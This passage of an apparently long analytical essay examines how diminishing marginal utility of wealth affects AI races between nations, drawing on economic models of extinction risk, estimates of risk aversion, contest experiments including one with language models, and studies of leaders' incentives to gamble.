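In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), the payoffs are in money. A player that deploys AGI pays an investment cost I. With probability π the AGI is aligned, and the player receives (1 − S) × V, where V is the AGI's economic value and S is the follower's share of the market, which the paper expects to be close to zero. Otherwise there is a global catastrophe with a monetised cost of D. The leader's expected payoff is:

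(1 − S) × π × V − (1 − π) × D − I

If π is one half, S is zero and the investment cost is negligible, deploying has a positive expected payoff whenever V is larger than D. A high enough estimate of AGI's economic value can therefore justify any risk short of certain catastrophe. This doesn't hold under bounded utility, because beyond some point a larger V adds almost no utility.

*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026) measures a nation's security as its own capability minus ψ times its rival's, where ψ sets how threatening the rival's capability is. This payoff is also linear and has no term for catastrophe, so an even split and a race at even odds have the same average value for any ψ. If ψ is 1, the two nations' payoffs add to zero, so no agreement can make both better off. A nation that cared only about relative capability would still prefer the split if its utility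 were concave in the capability gap, meaning that it cared more about avoiding a large disadvantage than about gaining a large advantage.

The assumptions of all seven models are:

| Model | Winner | Loser | Catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Armstrong and colleagues | 1 | 1 − e | 0 |
| *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* | 1 | 1 − W | −C, which can be worse than −1 |
| Bova and colleagues | 1 − τ × e_wc | (1 − τ)(1 − e) + τ(1 − e_wc) | 0 |
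| Abraham and colleagues | A | B | Both pay c |
| Aarne and Petrie | Up to 1.5, with cooperation at 1 | 0 | 0 |
| *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* | Linear in AGI's economic value | A market share close to zero | A monetary cost D |
| Catalini and colleagues | Own capability minus ψ times the rival's | The same formula | None |

### How much extinction risk a single planner accepts

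*The A.I. Dilemma*, by the economist Charles Jones (2023), specifies the curvature of utility over consumption but does not model a race. In the paper, a planner decides on everyone's behalf how long to use a powerful AI. Each year of use raises consumption by 10% but carries a 1% risk of human extinction. Jones says he made up the 1% figure to illustrate the trade-off.

The planner should continue until the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption, reaches the ratio of the growth rate to the annual risk, which is 10 here. Jones estimates that a year of life in the United States is worth about $250,000 and that annual consumption per person is about $40,000, so the value today is about 6. As people become richer, they have more to lose by dying, and an extra dollar means less to them. The value of a year of life therefore rises, at a speed that depends on gamma:

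| Utility curve | Growth in consumption before the planner stops | Years of use | Total risk of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logarithmic | 55-fold | 40 | 33% |
| Gamma 2 | 57% | 4.5 | 4% |
| Gamma 3 | 27% | 2.4 | 2% |

Jones doesn't calculate results for a gamma below 1, but his formula implies that a planner with linear or square-root utility would never stop using the AI, even though extinction would eventually become almost certain. The logarithmic result is also sensitive to the assumed risk. If the annual risk is 2%, the ratio is only 5, which is below today's value of life, so a planner with logarithmic utility or a higher gamma would not use the AI at all.

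In a second model, the planner faces a single risk of extinction when it adopts the AI, which then raises annual growth from 2% to 10%. With nearly logarithmic utility (a gamma of 1.01), the planner accepts a risk of up to 35%. The limit is 4.9% when gamma is 2 and 1.9% when gamma is 3. Jones then supposes that the AI immediately provides infinite consumption. With a gamma of 1 or less, the planner would accept any risk short of certain extinction, a result Jones finds unappealing. But the limit rises only to 7.1% when gamma is 2 and to 2.6% when gamma is 3.

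Bounded utility keeps these limits low because people in rich countries are already close to the maximum. If extinction has a utility of 0 and gamma is 2, matching today's value of life puts present utility at 6 and the maximum at 7. Even infinite wealth could add only 1, while extinction would subtract 6. If living standards would otherwise stand still, the planner should accept a risk of at most one in seven. But they would keep growing by 2% a year and gradually approach the same maximum, which halves the acceptable risk to 7.1%.

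Longer lives are an exception because they add years of utility instead of raising utility within a year. If the AI also halved the death rate, raising life expectancy from 100 to 200 years, the planner in the 10%-growth case would accept a risk of 29% when gamma is 2 and 26.5% when it is 3. Placing more weight on future generations strengthens this effect. When Jones lowers the discount rate enough, a planner offered both infinite consumption and the lower death rate accepts risks above 90%.

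However, medical advances do not necessarily make rivals more eager to win. If cures spread to the losing country, they raise the loser's payoff as well as the winner's, and so lower W. They would strengthen the case for developing AI quickly, but not for developing it before a rival.

### Whether rivals would accept the same risk

Population size cancels out of Jones's simpler model because everyone shares the gains and everyone dies in a catastrophe. A government that cared only about its own citizens would therefore choose the same level of risk as a planner who cared about the whole world, if it alone controlled the technology and its citizens were typical of the world's.

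Two governments with identical utility curves could disagree about when to stop using the AI if one is richer, because the value of life rises with consumption. At an annual risk of 2%, a country with American living standards and a gamma of 2 would not use the AI at all. A country half as rich with the same curve would use it for more than five years and accept a 10% risk of extinction. Jones argues more generally that people with low consumption would be more willing to gamble. The richer government could not stop the risk by itself.

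A larger difficulty is that a planner who declines to use the AI removes the risk, whereas a government that holds back still faces the risk from its rival. Suppose a rival is already racing and will certainly win if the government stays out, while joining would give each side an even chance. Set extinction at 0 and the ceiling on utility at 1, so that with a gamma of 2, life at today's living standards is worth 6/7. If losing would leave the government's people with those living standards, the government should join only if doing so cuts humanity's chance of survival by less than a thirteenth (7.7%). If defeat were worth 0.5, that threshold would rise to a third. If defeat were as bad as extinction, the government should always join.

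The risk that the rival has already created does not affect this comparison. A government that would refuse a 10% risk of extinction if it were the only developer might therefore join a race that already carried a 50% risk. Bounded utility would keep it out only if defeat would be tolerable or if joining would add substantially to the danger. In the RAND model, a second racer adds no danger, because the cost c is the same whether one country accelerates or both do. The best response to a rival that accelerates is always to accelerate too.

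Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn's *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* models firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety. Above a critical market size, the firms race even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value for them. According to UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, the model starts by assuming that firms see enormous value in being first and that unsafe AI could cause an existential catastrophe.

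Jones's planner can remove the risk by not using the AI. If a rival is willing to hold back, a government can also remove the risk by holding back, so Jones's limits apply more directly in that case.

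## How fast wealth loses value to people, and which goals do not saturate

Most of the results so far depend on whether gamma is above or below 1. Economists have estimated gamma for individuals, usually so that governments can compare gains to rich and poor people. The Washington Center for Equitable Growth's *Distributional weighting in benefit cost analysis is practical and effective* (2025) supports weighting a policy's effects by income. Two of the main methods give estimates of gamma close to 1, but both rely on ordinary incomes and goods that people can already buy.

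### Happiness at different incomes

*The Marginal Utility of Income* (Layard, Mayraz and Nickell, 2007) compared income with happiness in six surveys, which covered more than 50 countries between 1972 and 2005. Two of the surveys followed the same people in Germany and Britain for years. Together, the surveys contain about 212,000 answers from people aged 30 to 55, who rated their happiness or life satisfaction on scales that the economists converted to run from 0 to 10.

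They then estimated the gamma that best fitted the answers, after allowing for age, sex, education, marriage and employment. The estimates ran from 1.19 to 1.34, and the best single value was 1.26 (95% confidence interval 1.16 to 1.37). Results were similar across sex, age and education. The combined data ruled out logarithmic utility, though four of the six surveys did not on their own.

Being happy might make people earn more. When Layard and colleagues compared the same people at different times, the effect of income was about a third smaller, perhaps partly because of errors in reported incomes, but the curve had a similar shape. Lottery prizes offer a better test, since luck decides who gets them. Layard and colleagues cite Gardner and Oswald's 2007 study of medium-sized prizes as a first step. Prizes of that size can help show whether money makes people happier, but not what a thousandfold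 increase would do.

The happiness scale is another possible source of error. In one experiment, people rated the length of noises on a scale from 1 to 7 and put the longer noises too close together near the top. If people do the same with happiness, wealth will seem to lose value faster than it does. Layard and colleagues found that happier people's answers varied less from year to year, which is some evidence that they do, but correcting for it only lowered gamma from 1.26 to 1.24.

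A larger problem for applying the study to the AI race is that it compares people within the same country at the same time. It can't explain why a country's average happiness often stays about the same as incomes rise (the Easterlin paradox). If high earners are happy partly because they earn more than their neighbours, growth that enriched everyone equally would add less happiness than the curve predicts, while getting ahead of a rival could still matter just as much.

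### Hours of work and choices under risk

People's working hours provide an estimate of gamma that doesn't rely on reported happiness. *A Bound on Risk Aversion Using Labor Supply Elasticities* (Chetty, 2006) starts with someone who lives entirely on wages. A 1% pay rise earns this person 1% more for each hour of work, but it also makes them richer, which lowers the value of each extra dollar by gamma per cent. If gamma is above 1, the second effect is larger and the person works less.

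People don't cut their hours sharply when their pay rises. Chetty calculates an average gamma of 0.71, with a range of 0.15 to 1.78, from 33 sets of estimates covering groups such as married women, retired people and low-income families. Gamma could be higher if working makes people want to spend more, because they might then keep working even after money had lost much of its value to them. But spending falls by less than 10% when people lose their jobs and by less than 15% when they retire, so this effect can't be large, and allowing for it raises the average to 0.97. For gamma to be well above 2, people would have to reduce their hours more than any of the studies found.

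Studies of how people behave when they face risk disagree far more, as the examples that Layard and colleagues cite show:

| Evidence | Estimated gamma |
|---|---|
| Happiness surveys | 1.26 |
| Working hours | 0.71 to 0.97 |
| Choices on game shows | Close to 0 |
| Choices of insurance | Above 10 |
| The extra return investors demand for holding shares | About 30 or more |

Chetty concludes that the declining value of wealth can't explain most of the caution of investors and insurance buyers. He also cites economist Louis Kaplow's argument, which rules out high values of gamma. If gamma were 3, someone whose utility was already near its ceiling and who became ten times richer would pay about 1,000 times as much for the same reduction in the risk of death. Spending on safety doesn't rise nearly that steeply with income.

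*Discounting Disentangled* (Drupp, Freeman and colleagues, 2018) surveyed over 200 expert economists about the rate at which governments should discount future benefits. A standard formula, the Ramsey rule, sets this rate equal to impatience plus gamma times the growth rate, since an extra dollar will be worth less to people who are richer. More than three-quarters of the economists found a rate of 2% acceptable. With no impatience, that rate would imply a gamma of 1 if growth is 2%, or 2 if growth is 1%. But most of them didn't follow the formula, so their preferred rate doesn't reveal their view of gamma. They also answered a direct question about gamma, but their answers reflect ethical views about future generations as well as evidence, so they are a poor measure of how much anyone wants more wealth.

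The evidence from happiness and working hours makes linear utility implausible for ordinary people's own consumption. It doesn't settle whether gamma is above or below 1. A government with a gamma above 1 would accept a vanishing share of an enormous prize, while one with a gamma of 0.71 would insist on 9% of it at even odds. The figures are also averages, and leaders may not be typical. Layard and colleagues point out that their results don't show how much individuals differ within each group.

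### Extending the curve a thousandfold

Within a country, the incomes in these surveys differ by a factor of perhaps fifty or a hundred. Layard and colleagues also left out the highest and lowest 5% of incomes, where they found no clear relationship with happiness and suspected that errors or temporary changes in income were the reason. The estimate therefore leaves out many of the richest people, whose experience would be the best guide to the value of much greater wealth.

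Small differences in gamma matter far more after a thousandfold increase in wealth. An extra dollar would be worth about 1/135 of its value today if gamma is 0.71, 1/6,000 if it is 1.26, and 1/13,000 if it is 1.37.

The happiness scale stops working as a measure of utility at incomes this high. Suppose someone rates their life at 7 out of 10, and their satisfaction rises with income as it does near the average in the World Values Survey, one of the six surveys. With logarithmic utility, a thousandfold increase in income would raise the rating to 11.3, which is impossible. With a gamma of 1.26, the same increase would raise it to 9.0, and no income could raise it past 9.4. A scale that stops at 10 will eventually make utility look bounded, whether or not it is. People may also change what they mean by 10 once they have seen how much better life can be.

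Surveys also can't measure the value of goods that nobody can buy yet. Bostrom and colleagues suggest that, soon after superintelligence, ageing might no longer limit human lifespans. If each extra year of good life costs the same, a person with 1,000 times as much wealth could buy 1,000 times as many years. *Convergence and Compromise*, a Forethought essay on whether people with different values can still reach a very good future, describes someone who values 2,000 years of bliss twice as much as 1,000. That person's utility could be linear in wealth even if extra spending within any one year added almost nothing.

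Impatience would again limit the value of a longer life. Someone who values each year 2% less than the one before would value an endless life at only 50 times its first year. But Bostrom and colleagues add that people who expect to live very long may care more about the distant future.

### Whether people run out of uses for wealth

Bostrom and colleagues call a value "resource-satiable" if a limited amount of resources would almost fully satisfy it. They calculate that 5% of world output could provide everyone with $40,000 a year if the economy grew to 50 to 75 times its 2017 size, which would take about six doublings. At that level of wealth, a government that cared only slightly about poverty abroad could end it at little cost. Raising a very rich state's giving from nothing to 0.1% of its income would matter a great deal, but raising it from 0.1% to 10% might not matter much.

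Some values do not saturate, but Bostrom and colleagues expect most actors to have fairly rapidly diminishing utility in wealth. They mostly assume this rather than show it. The usual objection is that people have grown much richer over the centuries and kept finding new things to want. Working hours give this objection some support. Chetty's evidence includes the long decline in hours over the past century, which implies a slightly higher gamma than most of the other studies, but hours did not fall steeply enough to suggest that people had nearly all they wanted.

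Billionaires' behaviour is harder to interpret. Forethought estimates that they own about $16 trillion and give away around $50 billion a year. If their wealth earns 5% a year, they give away about 6% of their income. They reinvest most of the rest, so giving may still make up 20% to 50% of what they spend. Forethought takes this as weak evidence that greater wealth won't make people much more generous, especially if new technology gives them more ways to spend on themselves.

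People can keep finding uses for money even if their utility is sharply curved or bounded. Someone with a gamma of 2 still prefers a larger yacht to a smaller one, and will buy it if they have no better use for the money. Spending habits don't reveal how much of what they already have they would risk for the larger one, which is what matters for the race.

### Aims that can use any amount of resources

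Forethought argues that extra wealth usually loses value quickly for self-interested aims but more slowly for altruistic ones, where value may be linear in wealth. As people grow richer, they should therefore spend a larger fraction of their wealth on altruistic aims, even if they care about them very little.

Suppose an actor spends x units on itself and y on a cause, and has a utility of 1,000 × ln(x) + y. The first 1,000 units all go to its own consumption, because each of them adds more utility there than it would in the cause. Every later unit goes to the cause:

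| Total resources | Share spent on the cause |
|---|---|
| 10 units | 0% |
| 10,000 units | 90% |
| 1,000,000 units | 99.9% |

Like the government with a small linear concern in the earlier example, this actor would demand almost half of a million-unit prize at even odds. An estimate of gamma based on its present spending would miss the cause completely.

Forethought warns that the goals for which extra wealth loses value most slowly need not be moral. People might want to collect galaxies, build ever more shrines to themselves, or create a thousand blissful copies of themselves. Some moral goals are also easy to satisfy. Someone who wants their family to live well and the world to avoid disaster may see little reason to acquire a second galaxy.

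Linear aims could also become more common. Superintelligent advisers might persuade people to adopt them. People who care as much about the distant future as about today also have more reason to save, so their share of the world's wealth should grow. Forethought cautions that this growth takes time, and the major decisions may come first. An early agreement could later look like a mistake, as in the earlier example where China discovers that it has linear utility.

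### A fixed population and a growing one

A state may have concave utility simply because it has a limited number of citizens. If it divides R units equally among N people and adds up their utilities, its total is N × u(R/N). When N is fixed, the state has the same gamma as its citizens. If it can instead create new people and give each of them c units, it can support R/c people, and its total becomes:

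(R/c) × u(c)

Since c doesn't change, this is linear in R no matter how sharply u curves. Twice the resources support twice as many people at the same standard of living.

Jones's figures, described earlier, show how large the difference is. With a gamma of 2, they give life at present American living standards a utility of 6, with a ceiling of 7. If resources grow a thousandfold, the outcome depends on what happens to the population:

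| Population after thousandfold growth | Total utility compared with today | Having all the new total compared with half |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 1.17 times | 0.01% better |
| 32 times as large (grows with the square root of resources) | 37 times | 42% better |
| 1,000 times as large | 1,000 times | Twice as good |

A state with a fixed population should hardly care whether it gets half or all of the resources, but a state whose population can grow in proportion to its resources should care as much as an actor with linear utility. If population grows with the square root of resources, the state's total utility is exactly a square-root curve, even though each citizen has a gamma of 2.

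A state that wanted the largest possible total would go further and, by Jones's figures, create so many people that each lived on about 29% of present American consumption, which few governments would choose. The result also assumes that a government values people who don't exist yet as much as its present citizens. A government that cares only about its present citizens has concave utility, no matter how many people it could create.

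Voters' dislike of inequality may add some curvature. Oparina (2026) surveyed a representative sample of 2,068 people in Britain and found that the median respondent would value a one-point improvement for the least satisfied people about twice as much as the same improvement for the most satisfied. This is roughly equivalent to adding up the square roots of people's wellbeing rather than their wellbeing itself. If a government judged risks to everyone's wellbeing in the same way, its gamma would rise only from 1.26 to about 1.30, assuming an average satisfaction of 7 and the World Values Survey's relationship between income and satisfaction. Satisfaction changes so slowly with income that taking its square root makes little further difference.

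Human populations grow slowly, so a state's population will be close to fixed over the next few decades. Digital minds could change this, because they would be easy to copy. Bostrom and colleagues expect that societies would have to limit the creation of new minds or risk a population so large that each mind had barely enough to survive. If copies could vote, groups could use resources to copy themselves and outvote others. An agreement between two powers to limit the number of new minds might therefore help preserve an agreement to share resources, by keeping both governments' utility concave.

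### Rank and power

Growth doesn't settle a contest over positional goods, such as ranking first or, in Forethought's example, owning more galaxy-sized works of art than a rival. An even split may also be worth little to the rivals. If first place is worth 1 and second place 0, racing at even odds is worth 0.5 to each of two states, so a state that values a tie at less than that, say 0.3, would rather race. The two could still agree if they cared about different rankings. If one gives 70% of the weight to leadership in space and 30% to leadership in medicine, and the other does the reverse, each can lead where it cares most and get 0.7. This won't help if both mainly want military superiority.

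People may want only a limited amount of some kinds of power. Bostrom and colleagues think most people would rather be certain of controlling their own life than have a 10% chance of controlling ten people's lives and a 90% chance of controlling none. That is plausible for someone whose own freedom is at stake, but a ruler who already has that freedom and is choosing between power over one country and power over several may see the gamble differently.

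### What linear aims can still trade

Two actors with linear aims can sometimes gain from a deal even if racing is safe, provided the same resources can serve both aims. In an example from Forethought, one group wants beings to be blissful and another cares mainly about wisdom. They could create beings who are both blissful and wise. Suppose such a society achieved 80% of what each group could achieve if it controlled everything. Both groups would prefer this to racing at even odds, which is worth 50% on average. They would also prefer it to dividing the resources and pursuing their aims separately.

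Forethought doubts that linear aims will often be this compatible, because the best use of resources for one aim may be nearly worthless for the other. Similar aims can be the hardest to combine. For example, two believers who want to devote the universe to different gods have little to trade with each other, but either could probably make a good trade with an environmentalist.

The easiest trades are between an actor whose aims are linear and one whose aims are not. If one group would be content with a good society in the Milky Way and another wants to fill as many galaxies as possible, the first could take our galaxy and the second all the others, and each would get nearly everything it wants. Forethought adds that timing affects how easily a bargain can satisfy people with both kinds of aims. While they are still fairly poor, they may get most of what they want from goods that quickly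 become less valuable to them as they get more. Once they are very rich, they already have those goods, and their remaining wants are linear.

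## Experiments with contests, race games and politicians' choices under risk

Experiments can put people in a contest and record how hard they try to win, whereas surveys of income and happiness describe people who aren't competing. Economists have long asked whether cautious people try less hard than others, and in theory cautious people don't always do so.

### How risk aversion affects effort

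In a simple contest, two sides each have 100 units and compete for a prize of another 100. Each side's chance of winning equals its share of the total effort, so a side that spends x units while its rival spends y wins with probability x/(x + y). Neither gets its spending back. A side with linear utility spends until one more unit of effort adds only one unit to its average winnings:

100 × y / (x + y)² = 1

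If both sides have linear utility, each spends 25 units.

Risk aversion pulls this figure in two directions. Sahm (2017), in *Risk Aversion and Prudence in Contests*, compares effort to buying lottery tickets. A cautious side has a reason to buy fewer tickets, because their price leaves it poorer if it loses. But each ticket also makes losing less likely, which is a reason to buy more. Economists call these the gambling effect and the self-protection effect. For two identical sides, both appear in the condition that determines effort:

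[u(200 − x) − u(100 − x)] / 4x = [u′(200 − x) + u′(100 − x)] / 2

The left side is the utility a contestant gains when an extra unit of effort improves its odds. The right side is the utility it gives up by spending that unit, where u′ is the value of one more unit. A more sharply curved utility function changes both sides.

Konrad and Schlesinger (1997), in *Risk Aversion in Rent-Seeking and Rent-Augmenting Games*, concluded that either effect could be larger. Treich (2009), in *Risk-Aversion and Prudence in Rent-Seeking Games*, found that risk aversion lowers the effort of two identical sides only if they are also "prudent", meaning they would rather face a given gamble when rich than when poor. Every curve in the standard family with a gamma above 0 has this property.

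The result assumes that both sides pay for their effort. Liu, Rettenmaier and colleagues (2017), in *Risk and Risk Aversion Effects in Contests with Contingent Payments*, show that it reverses if only the winner pays, as when an investor covers a golfer's expenses in return for a share of any winnings. In the 100-unit contest, each side spends:

| Utility curve of both sides | Both pay for their effort | Only the winner pays |
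|---|---|---|
| Linear | 25 units | 33 units |
| Logarithmic | 22 units | 39 units |
| Gamma 2 | 19 units | 44 units |

Which column better matches an AI race depends on whether the loser keeps its savings. Suppose each power can spend up to its present 10 units on a race for 10,000. If the loser keeps whatever it didn't spend, a government with linear utility will spend all 10 units, one with logarithmic utility will spend 8.1, and one with a gamma of 2 will spend 3.3. In Forethought's example, though, the loser ends up with 1 unit no matter how much it saved. Saving then benefits only the winner, who hardly needs it, so all three governments should spend everything. Concave utility makes a government more willing to sign an agreement, but without one, it may race as hard as a government with linear utility.

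When both sides give up the resources they put into the contest, a cautious side is also likely to lose to a bolder one. In the 100-unit contest, a side with logarithmic utility wins 47% of the time against a linear rival, and one with a gamma of 2 wins 40% of the time. But *Risk Aversion in Contests* (Skaperdas and Gan, 1995) finds that when limited liability caps the loser's losses, the more risk-averse side always has the better chance of winning.

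Skaperdas and Gan also find that risk aversion makes no difference if the two sides divide the prize in proportion to their effort, since neither then faces a gamble. In the 100-unit contest, each would spend 25 units whatever its utility curve, which is more than two risk-averse sides would each spend if the winner took everything. Two powers that agreed to divide the gains from AI according to how advanced each was at a later date would therefore still have a strong reason to race. They would have much less reason if they fixed the shares in advance.

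Konrad and Schlesinger distinguish spending that improves a contestant's odds from spending that makes the prize larger. Risk aversion always reduces spending on the prize, because a larger prize benefits only the winner and so makes the gamble riskier. A risk-averse government in a race has more reason to spend money on getting AI first than on making it more useful.

### What people do in laboratory contests

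People in contest experiments usually spend far more than the theory predicts. Sheremeta (2013) reviewed a sample of these experiments and found median overspending of 72%. In the 100-unit contest, that would mean spending 43 units instead of 25, which would reduce each side's average gain from 25 units to 7. *Overbidding and heterogeneous behavior in contest experiments* (Chowdhury and Marini, 2023) re-examines pooled data from 30 experiments, in which overspending rises with the number of contestants.

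Sheremeta lists several possible explanations for overspending, including mistakes, distorted views of the odds and concern about how much other players get. The shape of the payoffs may also matter, because overspending can reduce a player's average payoff only slightly. If both players spend 43 units, either one could gain only about 5 units on average by switching to the best amount, about 23.

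Another explanation is that people enjoy winning. In an experiment published in 2010, Sheremeta invited people to bid for a prize worth nothing, and about 40% of them spent money on it. *Endowment Origin, Demographic Effects, and Individual Preferences in Contests*, which Sheremeta co-wrote, found that people who reported a higher utility for winning bid more, as did more risk-tolerant people. Most contest experiments likewise find that risk-averse people spend significantly less, according to Sahm.

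If the pleasure of winning fully explained the 72%, people would be acting as if victory in the 100-unit contest were worth an extra 72 units. Two linear actors who felt this way would each value an even chance of winning at 86 units if racing cost nothing, so no division of 100 units could satisfy both. Logarithmic actors would still be easy to satisfy. If winning 10,000 units felt like winning 17,200, each would need 131 units instead of 100 to stay out of the race.

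This calculation assumes that the pleasure grows in proportion to the prize. It might instead be worth a few pounds whatever the prize is, which would make it irrelevant to a choice about AI. Or leaders might value victory as a positional good, which more resources can't replace.

### An AI race with human players

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) recruited people online and paired them to play companies in a technology race. In every round, both players chose between Safe development, which moved them forward one step, and Unsafe development, which was dangerous but moved them 1.5 steps. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each round, so nobody knew which round would be the last.

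The players also earned a little each round. If both chose Safe, they got 1 unit each, and if both chose Unsafe, they got 2 each. If only one chose Unsafe, that player got 2.4 and the other got 0.6. Whoever had moved furthest by the end won 100 units, or 50 if the players tied. But a player who won or tied could suffer a setback and lose everything they had earned in the race. The risk was proportional to the fraction of rounds in which that player had chosen Unsafe, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the version of the game.

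Average earnings for two simple strategies, assuming the expected nine rounds, show how much this maximum changes the game:

| Maximum risk of a setback | Earnings if both always choose Safe | Earnings if both always choose Unsafe | How often people chose Unsafe after round one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 units | 61 units | 64% |
| 60% | 59 units | 27 units | 56% |
| 90% | 59 units | 7 units | 56% |

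At a maximum risk of 10%, two reckless players do slightly better than two careful ones, so the game is hardly a dilemma. At 90%, recklessness is disastrous for both, but each still has an incentive to choose Unsafe. A player who chose Unsafe once in nine rounds against an opponent who always chose Safe would win the whole prize with only a 10% risk of a setback, and would earn about 99 units on average instead of 59.

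Fernández Domingos and Han preregistered two main predictions, and the data supported neither. They expected people to choose Unsafe less often when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, and expected people's attitudes to risk to predict their choices. To measure those attitudes, they had everyone first choose among six gambles, ranging from a guaranteed 28 units to an even chance of 2 or 70.

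When the researchers looked for other patterns, they found that a player's odds of choosing Unsafe were about 2.4 times as high if the rival had just done so. The association was smaller, and just short of statistical significance, in an analysis that allowed for lasting differences between pairs. Fernández Domingos and Han warn that it may not be causal, since each choice depends on the whole history of the race.

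The evidence that falling behind makes people reckless is weaker than the paper's title suggests. In the paper's most detailed analysis, players who were further behind chose Unsafe more often if both players had chosen Safe in the previous round, but this result only just reached statistical significance. If the player had chosen Unsafe in the previous round, the estimated effect of being behind was the opposite. In a simpler analysis, players who were ahead chose Unsafe slightly more often.

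This game also can't show whether people would rather share than race, since the players couldn't talk to each other or agree to divide the prize. They could share it safely only if both avoided getting ahead. A setback also hurt only the player who took the risk, whereas an AI catastrophe could hurt both sides.

### The same race with language models

Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, had seven language models play the same game, each against a copy of itself. In the first five rounds, people chose Unsafe 56% of the time. The models' rates ranged from 17% for OpenAI's GPT-5-nano to 83% for Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 averaged 33%, but chose Unsafe almost every time when the maximum risk was 10% and almost never when it was 90%.

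People also played in more varied ways than any of the models. Pham and colleagues grouped all the players' opening rounds by similarity and found 11 common patterns. Humans used all 11, while Claude Opus 5 used only two. GPT-5.4-nano chose Unsafe 54% of the time, nearly the same rate as people, but its rival's last move was a poor predictor of its next one. For people, the rival's last move was the best predictor.

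The models' attitude to risk depended heavily on their instructions. Pham and colleagues told some models that they represented an executive whose taste for risk was described on a six-step scale, based on the gambles in the human experiment. Moving from the most cautious description to the boldest raised the rate of Unsafe choices by 50 to 98 percentage points. Among people, attitudes to risk had almost no correlation with Unsafe choices. If a government used such a model to simulate a rival, the results would mostly reflect how the government had described that rival.

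The models may not have understood the game well enough for their choices to reflect any preference. Pham and colleagues tested the comprehension of a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. It recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time, but worked out how a move changed the state of the race only 22% of the time and calculated an expected payoff correctly only 17% of the time. The seven models that played the main game may be better at this, but only Qwen took the full test.

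### What small stakes can show

The prize in the human race game was £2, small enough for Arrow's result about near-indifference to risk to apply. Fabella (1992), in *A note on the Tullock dissipation rate*, proved a version of this for contests, in which risk-averse players' spending approaches that of players who are indifferent to risk as the prize shrinks. In the simple contest described above, someone with logarithmic utility and £20,000 should spend about two parts in a billion less on a £2 prize than someone indifferent to risk.

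So when cautious people spend noticeably less in laboratory contests, the declining value of extra wealth can't be the reason. They may dislike gambling itself or misjudge the odds. The null result in the race game therefore also isn't evidence against concave utility over large fortunes.

Experiments with small stakes are more informative about motives that don't depend on the size of the prize. Even when little money is involved, people overspend to win and respond to a rival's last move, and larger stakes wouldn't necessarily remove either habit. But the participants in laboratory contests are usually students, who decide alone within minutes. A government has advisers and more time, which should reduce simple mistakes, though it can't practise a race that happens only once.

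### Politicians and voters

Experiments on politicians have the opposite weakness, because they involve the right people but hypothetical stakes. In *Nonrepresentative Representatives* (2018), Sheffer, Loewen and colleagues gave decision tasks to sitting politicians in Belgium, Canada and Israel and compared them with ordinary citizens. One task was based on a problem by the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, in which a disease threatens 600 people. One programme will certainly save 200 of them, while the other has a one-in-three chance of saving everyone and otherwise saves nobody.

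In Tversky and Kahneman's original experiment, 72% of people chose the certain programme. A second group read about the same two programmes in terms of deaths, as a choice between 400 certain deaths and a one-in-three chance that nobody would die, and 78% chose the gamble. Sheffer and colleagues found that the wording strongly affected politicians' choices too.

A single utility curve can't explain this pattern, because the outcomes are the same in both versions. People seem to judge outcomes as gains or losses from some starting point, and to take more risks to avoid a loss. In an AI race, a government that now has 10 units would see an even split, which gives it 5,000, as a large gain if it compared the split with what it has now. A government that already expects to win 10,000 would see the same split as losing half, and might gamble to avoid it. An estimate of gamma would be a poor guide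 to either choice unless we also knew which comparison the government's leaders were making.

Politicians were also more inclined than citizens to persist with a policy that had already cost a lot, and to prefer whichever option the researchers presented as the status quo. Both tendencies would make a race harder to stop once governments had spent heavily on it. The preference for the status quo could also help preserve an agreement already in force.

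Leaders who want to share also have to persuade voters, some of whom may care more about beating a rival than about getting richer. Mutz and Kim tested this in *The Impact of In-group Favoritism on Trade Preferences* (2017), a survey experiment that varied whether Americans and people in a partner country would gain or lose from a trade policy. Americans generally cared more about gains to their own country than about the two countries' total gains. Some, who saw the world as highly competitive, preferred a policy that helped the United States and hurt its partner over one that helped both.

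Voters like these might prefer an agreement that gave the United States 5,000 units and China nothing to one that gave each country 5,000. But a race doesn't guarantee that result. The survey described policies with known effects, so it can't show whether the same people would risk losing a race.

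## How leaders and states have behaved when resources could be divided

Politicians in experiments risk nothing, but many leaders have had to make real choices between accepting a loss and gambling on victory. Their choices are poor evidence of a country's utility curve, because a leader may have much more or much less to lose than the country does.

### What leaders stand to lose

Suppose a leader cares only about staying in power, and supporters will remove any leader who secures less than 4,000 of the 10,000 units. In the earlier deal, where China had logarithmic utility and the United States had linear utility, Nash's rule gave China 1,379 units. This leader would reject that offer and race, however poor the odds, although the country would rather have 100 units than race at even odds. If the offer were 5,000 units, the leader would accept it even with a 99% chance of winning the race.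 Anyone who inferred the country's utility curve from either decision would get the wrong curve.

Political scientists call one version of this problem gambling for resurrection. Downs and Rocke (1994), in *Conflict, Agency, and Gambling for Resurrection*, treat a head of state as an agent who knows more about a foreign war than the citizens do. Citizens can't easily tell bad luck from bad judgement, so they may remove any leader whose war fails. The threat of removal discourages reckless wars, but it also gives leaders a reason to continue a war they are already losing, because stopping would mean losing office and fighting on leaves a small chance of keeping it. The citizens suffer the harm from the extra fighting.

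The danger a leader faces after losing office depends on how they lose it. *Which Way Out?* (Goemans, 2008) compiled data on 2,130 leaders from 164 countries who held power between 1919 and 2003. About 8% of those who left in a regular way, for instance through an election or a term limit, suffered exile, prison or death within a year. Among those who left in an irregular way, usually through a coup, revolt or assassination, 80% did, with 41% going into exile, 22% going to prison and 18% dying.

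These rates show when a leader who only wants to avoid punishment should gamble on fighting, assuming that victory would keep the leader safely in office and defeat would lead to an irregular exit. A leader who expects to lose the next election faces an 8% risk of punishment, and should fight only if the chance of victory is above 90%. A leader who expects a coup already faces an 80% risk, and should fight however small the chance of victory. In an earlier study, Goemans used similar reasoning to explain why German and Russian leaders kept fighting the First World War after they realised they were losing. They expected even a modest defeat to cost them their power and perhaps their lives, so a worse defeat could add little to their punishment.

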